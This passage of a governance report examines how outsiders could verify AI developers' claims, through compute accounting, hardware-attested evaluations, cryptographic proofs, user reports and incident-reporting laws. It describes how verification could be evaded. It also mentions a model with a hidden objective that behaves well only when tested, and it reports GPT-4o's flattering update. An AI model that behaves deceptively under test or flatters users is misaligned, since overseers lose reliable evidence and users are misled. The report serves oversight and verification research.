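| Telling training from serving by power draw | Probably easy to defeat without access to code | What kind of job is running |

The checks they considered ready count and locate equipment, while checks that would establish what the equipment is doing are mostly immature. A possible exception is limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of numbers that describe how to adjust the model, whereas a chip serving text needs to send and receive little data. An inspector could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could answer text questions but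 would be very inefficient at training a large model together. This requires only minor changes to existing technology, and the inspector would not need to read any code. However, it could also prevent legitimate work with images and video.

Inspectors could also account for every hour of chip time. The 71,000 chips in the example provide about 153 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 100 million of those hours, the remaining 53 million are too few for such a run. Because the total is known, inspectors can detect a missing job even if the developer wrote the log.

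The total has to be accurate, though. If a satellite estimate put it too low by a factor of 1.4, the site would have another 61 million chip-hours, easily enough for a secret run. Inspectors would need to count the chips and confirm the logged jobs, perhaps by repeating a sample, but a developer would be reluctant to let its code leave the building.

Some researchers are trying to measure whether chips are busy without relying on the manufacturer's counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tested small tasks whose running time changes when a chip is also doing other work. Such a test can show that a chip is in use, but a hardware-signed record of which program ran would be more specific.

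A regulator checking a domestic company has an easier job than a government checking a rival state. The regulator may be able to send inspectors and question staff under oath, and few companies could spend billions on deception. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology.

### Ways round the records

Outsiders hold the fewest records when a developer owns its data centres. Google designs AI chips, runs them in its own buildings and trains models on them, so it holds the records that a chip maker and a cloud provider would otherwise keep. Outsiders still have electricity meter readings, permits and satellite images.

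Anthropic is moving partly in this direction. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease data centres from partners that obtain the land and power and manage the buildings. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may then learn less about Anthropic's work, but the partners should still know how much power the company uses.

Smuggled chips would be missing from a register of declared sites. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because, from a distance, they are hard to tell from other computers. The two would therefore track chips from the factory rather than rely on searching for secret data centres.

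A developer could also split a training run across several sites. Fourteen sites with 5,000 chips each would nearly match the 71,000 chips in the example, and each would draw only about 7 MW. Epoch AI thinks sites under 100 MW are less likely to come to public notice. Developers have little reason to split runs this way while large runs are legal, but a ban would give them one.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as AI gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure is for running models, and training may follow a different trend. But if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell only threefold a year, then a year later the 90-day run would take 30 days and use about 0.7 × 10²⁶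 FLOP, below the threshold in SB-53. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would bring such a model back under the law, but the 100 MW site could then cross it in about four days, so a regulator would have many more runs to examine.

### Could outsiders confirm Anthropic's training delay?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the news to Amodei, so it is not independent confirmation.

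StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter asked whether anyone could tell the delay from a normal cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the later stages.

Nobody can answer that question from satellite images, because a data centre looks the same from above whichever job it is doing. Chip sales don't help either, since Anthropic kept its chips. Total electricity use is unlikely to help much, because the company didn't stop its other research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because that other research continued.

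The earlier calculation from Anthropic's spending shows roughly how small a trace a training run might leave. If the company has a million chips, a run on 71,000 of them, about 7 per cent, could just pass 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks. Anthropic could switch those chips between pretraining and other work without much effect on its total power use. Its next model may well need a larger run, which would be easier to notice, but only for someone who could see what the chips were doing.

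Cloud providers are the outsiders best placed to notice a pretraining run. Pretraining keeps a large block of chips exchanging data for weeks, and a company that runs the network between them might recognise the traffic. One provider's records could show that the announcement was false, but an investigator trying to confirm that it was true would need records from every provider and from any data centre Anthropic leases directly, because the run could have taken place at a site whose records were missing.

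Even complete records of chip use would show only that no pretraining took place in those weeks, not that Anthropic had intended to start in November. To establish that intention, an investigator would need the company's plans, or perhaps an earlier booking for a large block of chips that Anthropic then put to other uses.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a record meant to let outsiders trust a company that says it is slowing down. The developer would log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor would verify the result. In the paper's example, 64 per cent goes to research that improves capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers. But pretraining and experiments on better training methods both count as capabilities research. If Anthropic moved chips from pretraining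 to these experiments, the published 64 per cent would stay the same, and only an auditor who examined the log would see the change.

Evaluators with access inside Anthropic could now check that log. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such access lets evaluators observe models during training and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. They could compare the job logs with the plans from before November and publish their conclusion.

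The public might have to accept that conclusion without seeing the evidence, because Anthropic regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

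## Signed records of what was run

An AI evaluation leaves no record outside the developer's computers, but several research groups think developers could create one on purpose. The computer running the test would produce a signed statement of the model, the test and the result, and anyone could check the signature.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

The basic tool is a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its hash. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single number in a model's parameters gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model, and an inspector who later receives a file can hash it to check whether it is the same model.

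A digital signature shows who signed a document and that nobody has changed it since, but the document may still be false. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can use the public key to check it.

In an append-only log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. Suppose a developer runs a hacking test four times and logs the results. The table shortens the hashes to four characters.

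| Entry | Result | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 48% | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 57% | b204 | 09fa |
| 4 | 50% | 09fa | e6d3 |

The average is 51 per cent. If the developer's policy calls for stronger protections at 50 per cent, the developer might want to delete the third run, which would lower the average to 49. But entry 4 contains 09fa, which would then match nothing. The developer could replace 09fa with b204, but then the hash of entry 4 would no longer be e6d3. A regulator who had received e6d3 on the day of the test would notice the change, even without a copy of the rest of the log.

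If no outside party has the latest hash, the developer can rebuild the whole chain undetected. The log also can't show runs that the developer never entered.

### An attested evaluation, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose in *Attestable Audits* that the hardware sign the record. Their design uses an enclave, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what runs there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program and data it ran.

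The evaluation goes as follows:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the program that will run and mark them.
2. An enclave starts up from published software and creates a fresh encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the key and the hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with the one they expect. If it matches, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
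4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result. Neither side sees the other's files.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.
6. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

The signature has to cover the result as well as the two hashes. The paper's text describes signing all three, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. If a system followed the pseudocode exactly, someone could change the published result without invalidating the signature.

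### Prototypes and costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They had to compress the model because the enclave had little memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models.

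The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a GPU, so 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in their price table that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The researchers expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

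Google has since tested one of its own commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on such a GPU, an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the extra computing at under 5 per cent. A 2024 trial of the same software used the tiny GPT-2 and a test with five rows.

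The pilot improved custody, because AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves. But AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, because Google could not easily rewrite its model to use only open-source components. Google's service also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against them, but here the cloud company was also the developer being tested.

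Larger models are harder to test this way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill the memory of at least 13 H100s, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current GPU enclaves do not span several chips. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of many machines.

### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly while keeping chosen parts of it secret. A developer could publish a hash of its model, or a similar commitment, and later prove that this model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the parameters. A verifier can check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

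Producing the proof is slow because the software has to turn every multiplication in the model into equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews current systems, including zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text of 2,048 tokens correctly. Proving the same for 200 texts of that length would take nearly 45 hours on one GPU, not counting proofs of any long answers. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less.

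This overhead may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a figure of 53 tokens a second from a vendor, Attestable, for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is about 20 times as many tokens a second as zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large, although the systems differ too much for an exact comparison.

Another way to save time is to prove only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided one run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and had the software commit to the values passing between them before it received the selection of chunks to prove. It then proved the first and last chunks and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. If exactly one of the 161 chunks between the first and last was false, the chance of catching it was only 3 in 161, or 1.9 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 160 independent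 audits of the same fault.

A developer could also cheat by committing to a false run, seeing which chunks the sample picked, and starting again until the sample missed the false ones. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. To prevent this, Lim and Yong require an outside service to record one commitment per request before anyone draws the sample. Even a cryptographic proof therefore needs an outsider to make sure the developer doesn't discard unwelcome attempts.

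The proof also covers a slightly different model, because the system replaces the usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In a test on the smaller TinyLlama, the original and whole-number versions of the model chose the same next token about 85 per cent of the time. The two versions might therefore get different safety scores.

### Checking training by sample

Developers and cloud companies also fine-tune models, or train them further on new data. A customer who pays for this cannot easily tell whether the provider skipped half the training or later answered questions with a cheaper model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that lets the customer check.

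With AFTUNE, training runs on ordinary GPUs at nearly full speed. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of each block. After training ends, the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave repeats their calculations and compares the results with the recorded values. Since the enclave loads only one block at a time, 16 gigabytes of protected memory were enough.

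In trials on two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE lengthened training by 11 to 36 per cent, depending on block size. Recording the models' answers in the same way added 4 to 15 per cent to response times. Storage was a heavier burden, at 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

The chance of detection depends on how much of the record the cheating affects. If a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5 per cent of the blocks would expose a provider that skipped a quarter of the training 87 per cent of the time. Someone who altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step would escape detection about half the time even if the customer checked half the blocks.

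Rounding errors also make cheating harder to detect. Different chips give slightly different results, so the enclave has to tolerate small mismatches. Jin and colleagues found that with the 16-bit numbers common in AI, an attacker could change a model's answer with alterations about as small as normal rounding errors. They recommend checking answers with at least 32-bit numbers, which take up at least twice as much memory as 16-bit ones.

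| Method | Model tested | Reported cost | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested evaluation (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | About 48 times the price of a GPU | This model got this result on this test |
| Attested evaluation (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% more computing | The same, if Google's uninspected code is sound |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes per 2,048-token text | This model gave this output for this input |
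| Sampled proof (Lim and Yong) | Llama-2-70B | 21 minutes for one run | The sampled parts of the calculation are correct |
| Sampled training record (Jin and colleagues) | 8 and 14 billion parameters | 11–36% longer training | The sampled parts of training followed the agreed procedure |

### What a valid signature leaves open

An enclave will sign a score whether the 200 questions behind it were easy or hard. Scher and Thiergart consider the security of basic evaluations nearly solved in theory, but think that measuring the right things and getting a model to show its full ability will take much longer. A signature also doesn't help with the problem Seth and Sankarapu describe, in which a model with a hidden objective behaves well whenever someone tests it.

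The model that customers use may also differ from the one in the signed record. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the customers' model inside an enclave too. The enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one, and otherwise returns each answer with a signed statement. Microsoft already sells something similar. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its service publishes a policy, which customers can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

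A loophole in the design by Schnabl and colleagues lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one. In their trial, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the full one 58.9 per cent. An audit of dangerous capabilities could understate what the deployed model can do by a similar amount.

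Updates also cause difficulty, because even a trivial one changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident version histories that would show how much a model had changed since its evaluation. But a small change can matter a great deal, as in Brundage and colleagues' example of switching off a safety feature.

### Committing to a plan and counting the runs

A developer could still run a test ten times and publish only the signed result that suited it best. To prevent this, it could write a plan before testing that specifies the model, the questions, the tools, the number of runs and how it will calculate the published score. It would give the plan's hash to an outside registry and publish the plan afterwards, so that anyone could check that it had not changed. The enclave would number and sign every run. If the plan specified the average of four runs, readers could see that a report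 based on three was incomplete.

Some researchers already work roughly this way. For each external test in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), the researchers recorded the hashes of the system, the data and the scoring program before producing any model output, and ran the test once. When they found a measurement flaw in other tests, they added a dated amendment to the latest plan before reading any of its results. A hash doesn't show when it was made, so this order of events convinces a sceptic only if someone else received each hash at the time.

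Failed runs need a rule as well, or a developer could stop a test that was going badly and call it a crash. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the software would start only if the plan was identical to the committed version, and recorded every run. One part of the experiment failed five times, and the researchers reported it as missing data. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if it never finishes. If the allowance were a 5 per cent chance of a false success, split equally among ten audits, each audit could have at most a 0.5 per cent chance.

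These rules don't cover practice runs before the developer commits to a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) ruled them out by registering its plan in March 2026, before the models it tested existed. A developer could register its plan before training starts, but once it has a model, it can run any test it owns as often as it likes.

Private tests are a better solution. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each enclave creates a new key, so the auditor must resend the test for every run and can count the runs without relying on the developer's log. The developer could still practise on similar questions, but this would give it only a rough idea of its score on the private ones. The method works best if the auditor is free to publish the number of runs.

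Accounting for chip time could help inspectors find a secret training run, but it would help much less with evaluations. An evaluation may take only a few of the millions of chip-hours a large developer uses.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

A signature from an enclave is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's protection of the keys. Anyone who extracted a chip's private key could sign results for tests that never took place. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer about them.

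Researchers have broken several enclave designs. Some attacks reveal secrets through indirect signs of what the processor is doing, while others interrupt the processor at harmful moments or give it false information about where its data is in memory. Manufacturers can fix many of these faults with updates. The attestation includes software versions, so a checker can reject an out-of-date machine.

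Physical access is a bigger concern. Companies usually buy enclaves to protect their data from the owner of the machine. A developer that evaluates its model in its own data centre is the owner, and it has time and a motive to tamper. According to Scher and Thiergart, Nvidia did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks. But they worry mainly about governments, and a company would risk a great deal by attacking its own hardware to improve a test score. Running the evaluation in a data centre that the developer doesn't control would further reduce the risk of tampering.

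Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them. This makes the result more trustworthy but also makes a leak more likely, because a break in any one chip could expose the model or the test.

### Comparison with paper plant logs

A well-designed digital log would have made some of the concealment at Japanese reactors much harder. If the alarm system at Shika 1 had linked its entries by hashes and sent the latest hash to the regulator every minute, nobody could have cut the accident out of the printout without leaving an obvious break in the chain.

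But staff at Shika also left the accident out of the handover log, and a signature can't protect a record that was never made. Signing wouldn't have exposed the false sea-water temperatures at Fukushima Daiichi 1 either, because the plant computer that produced them would also have signed them.

Digital records therefore clearly improve on paper when a machine makes the entry automatically and an outsider promptly receives the hash. Alarm systems can work this way, and so can an AI service that signs every answer. A developer's evaluation is closer to the handover log because someone has to decide to run it inside the enclave. A regulator could refuse to accept any score without an attestation, which would stop developers from reporting invented or altered figures. But a developer could still run a similar test privately, get a worrying result and never request the official test. The regulator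 would then probably learn of the private test only from someone who had seen the result.

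## Reports from users, victims, customers and insiders

After a developer releases a model, people outside the company have records of what the model does. Users have their conversations, business customers log its answers, and a company that is attacked has logs from its own machines. These records cover real use, which evaluations can only simulate.

### What people outside hold

A conversation with a chatbot creates its own transcript, so it passes the test of origin. Custody is weaker because the developer keeps the original on its servers, and the user usually has a copy in an app or a screenshot, which anyone can easily edit. A screenshot may also leave out an earlier instruction that explains a strange answer.

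Whether a user's report is relevant depends on the claim it is used to support. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, and the model replied with aphorisms praising hunger. The transcript is good evidence that the model would give such an answer, but not of how many people who really had an eating disorder received one.

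Businesses that build a model into their own software can keep better records, because their programs can store every request and answer automatically and nobody at the developer can alter those copies. Comparing the log with the bill provides a small additional check. If a developer charges for 50 million tokens and the customer's log shows 30 million, either the bill is wrong or somebody else is using the customer's account. But the charge doesn't depend on whether the answers were safe or dangerous.

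| Record | Origin | Custody | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's transcript or screenshot | The conversation creates the transcript, but the user has to take the screenshot | User, with the original at the developer | What the model said on one occasion | Only what users choose to share |
| Business customer's log | Software saves each exchange | Customer | How often the model failed in that customer's work | Good for one customer |
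| Bill | Use creates the charge | Developer writes it and the customer keeps a copy | Amount of use | One account |
| Attacked company's system logs | The attack creates them | Victim, unless the intruder deletes them | What the attacker did, but rarely which model helped | Misses machines that kept no log |

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users complained that the new version flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

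Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour had looked good, and the small number of users who received the update in a trial had seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update. The safety tests that could block a launch were mainly about people trying to misuse the model.

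Users' ratings had also helped to cause the fault. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A total of thumbs-up ratings would therefore have made the fault look like an improvement. The public complaints were more informative because they included the text of the conversations, and anyone with an account could try a similar question the same evening. Once OpenAI restored the old version, outsiders could no longer make that check and had only their saved conversations.

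OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce the update prominently, so many users noticed the difference without being told to look for one. Users can confirm the dates and the behaviour in OpenAI's account, but they cannot check what it says about its test results or its testers' misgivings. Its admission that it overrode those misgivings is easier to believe because it is embarrassing.

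### The Claude bugs of August 2025

Anthropic's case took weeks instead of days. From 5 August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, at first 0.8 per cent of them, according to Anthropic's post-mortem. The share rose after 29 August and reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A second bug corrupted some answers from 25 August, and a third worsened Claude Haiku 3.5's word selection for almost two weeks.

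If the first fault had affected all users equally, a user who sent 50 requests would have received an average of 0.4 bad answers at the early rate and eight at the peak. Few people would have suspected a fault in early August, because an occasional poor answer was normal. By late August, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

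Anthropic's internal checks had missed the problem. In its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for "detailed community reports" that helped it isolate the bugs. The notice of 9 September described two bugs, and the company said it was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. The post-mortem of 17 September described three, including one that had affected Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August. As with Dominion's two reports on Millstone, readers can compare the statements and see how the company's account changed.

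Although there were many reports, they did not point to one cause, because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Some users suspected Anthropic of quietly limiting the model to save computing power. The company denied ever doing this, and a user's transcript could not settle the matter, since a bad answer looks much the same whether a bug or deliberate limiting caused it. Only Anthropic had the routing records needed to calculate the 16 per cent figure.

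Both companies corrected a fault that their own evaluations had missed, so user reports are a valuable check on ordinary quality and tone. They are much less useful for detecting dangerous capabilities, because a person who gets good advice on making a weapon has no reason to complain.

### Binance's inquiry into its own theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers began taking about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The theft left an outside record that is arguably better than a grid operator's. Cryptocurrencies record transfers on public ledgers held on many computers, so neither Binance nor the thieves could hide the movement of the money. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 233.46 million units of the currency XRP left five Binance wallets within four minutes. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*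 (Greig, 2026) reports that the research firm Elliptic later followed the funds through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions.

The ledgers show that the money left and where it went. Outsiders depend on Binance's incident report, published on 3 November, for how the thieves got in. According to the report, the campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded a malicious version of a developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learnt who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a job at a nonexistent company and set a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start the transfers.

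Only Binance's records therefore show AI's role, and those records have gaps. The company's security software failed to detect the malware, and the attackers removed traces of the first break-in. If the internal tool ran on an outside developer's model, that developer might have a second copy of the commands, but no obvious way to know they came from a thief.

Binance also has an interest in the story, because a "sophisticated, multi-stage campaign", as the company called it, reflects less badly on an exchange than a simple mistake. It has hired an independent security firm to validate its findings, but that firm is working from Binance's own computers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. None of this casts doubt on the size of the loss, which anyone can check against the ledgers.

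### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports an estimated 120 children killed. The US military had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign with the help of Maven, a targeting platform that ran Claude. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike.

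Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) describes a court filing in which Anthropic argued that it has no visibility into its models and cannot shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which accused it of interfering in military operations. It therefore had a motive to stress its lack of control, but its claim is consistent with how classified networks work.

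Amodei also maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. He could know that from how the platform is supposed to operate, but he would need the records of the strike to know how carefully anyone had reviewed this target, or whether Claude had handled any of the information about it.

Those records belong to the customer. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon publish the findings of its investigation. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Newsweek reported the same in late November. The EconoTimes article also relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a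 target. Even if that is right, Claude's part in the recommendation remains unknown, because Maven combines several kinds of software and data.

Anthropic does not control the Pentagon's records, so they pass the custody test for a claim made by Anthropic. But the Pentagon is both the customer and the party under investigation, and the public has no access to its records.

Anthropic can see far more on its ordinary service than on classified networks. In September 2026 it said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to track US naval forces and research weaknesses in ships' systems (Schuler, 2026, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*). Anthropic's own count of misuse would include that user but omit anything that happened on a classified network. Readers could easily conclude that less misuse happens on classified networks, when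 Anthropic may just see less of it there.

### Court orders for ChatGPT logs

A court can sometimes give outsiders access to the developer's own copy of user conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and in May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new conversations ended that September after the parties reached an agreement.

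In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

A sample like this can be used to estimate how often a failure occurs because it includes the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Collections of screenshots and Reddit complaints leave those out, so they can't provide such an estimate, however large they are. Suppose a failure appears in 2,000 of the 20 million conversations, or 0.01 per cent. If the sample is random, the standard error of the count is about √2,000, or 45, so the true rate is very probably between 0.0096 and 0.0104 per cent.

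Safety researchers cannot use the sample of logs. The publishers' lawyers and experts receive it under confidentiality rules to look for copied journalism. It does not cover models released after 2024, and OpenAI extracted the data. A regulator could ask for a similar sample for safety purposes, but it would have to justify reading millions of private conversations, some of them about illness or crime.

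The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades nine AI companies, notes a growing number of wrongful-death suits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents relied on conversations they had found on their son's phone. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The parents already had their son's copy of the conversations, and the lawsuit lets them demand the company's records of the same exchanges, including any internal warnings. With these records, it is much easier to prove what the chatbot wrote than what effect it had.

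### What developers must report

Lawsuits follow harm and can take years. Three recent laws instead oblige developers to tell a public authority about serious incidents.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
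| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

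The EU code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or rights.

SB-53's narrower list covers deaths or injuries that result from theft of a model's parameters or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means certain kinds of event that kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk is covered too, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

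None of the four cases above clearly fits California's definition. The flattering GPT-4o and the faulty Claude servers caused no catastrophe. Binance lost more than $1 billion, but people directed the theft, and the law covers thefts that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which would probably exclude the Minab strike. The European definition could cover a death linked to a chatbot, but it too lets companies decide whether to report flattery and bad code.

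A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also does little to speed up discovery. The first Claude bug ran for more than three weeks before complaints became widespread, and the deadline would not have started in that time. A four-hour limit works well for nuclear plants because the licensee cannot overlook a scram at full power.

None of the California, New York and EU laws required a public count before 2027. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, and the state's law also lets members of the public report incidents. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the EU treats companies' submissions as confidential.

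Kolt and colleagues proposed a scheme in which developers would also report near misses. Reports on harms and safeguards would circulate more widely, among governments, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive them only if it contributed its own. This would reward companies for reporting, though a company could still qualify by submitting only its least embarrassing cases.

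### Public incident databases

Until official totals appear, anyone who wants to count AI incidents has to use public databases, which collect cases in different ways.

| Database | How it collects cases | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event | Harm that nobody writes about |
| OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software finds news articles, and AI classifies and summarises them | The same, plus cases the software misreads |
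| AIAAIC Repository | Volunteers and members of the public propose cases, mostly from the press | Harm that nobody writes about |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations submit incidents in confidence and receive anonymised data | Organisations that do not take part |

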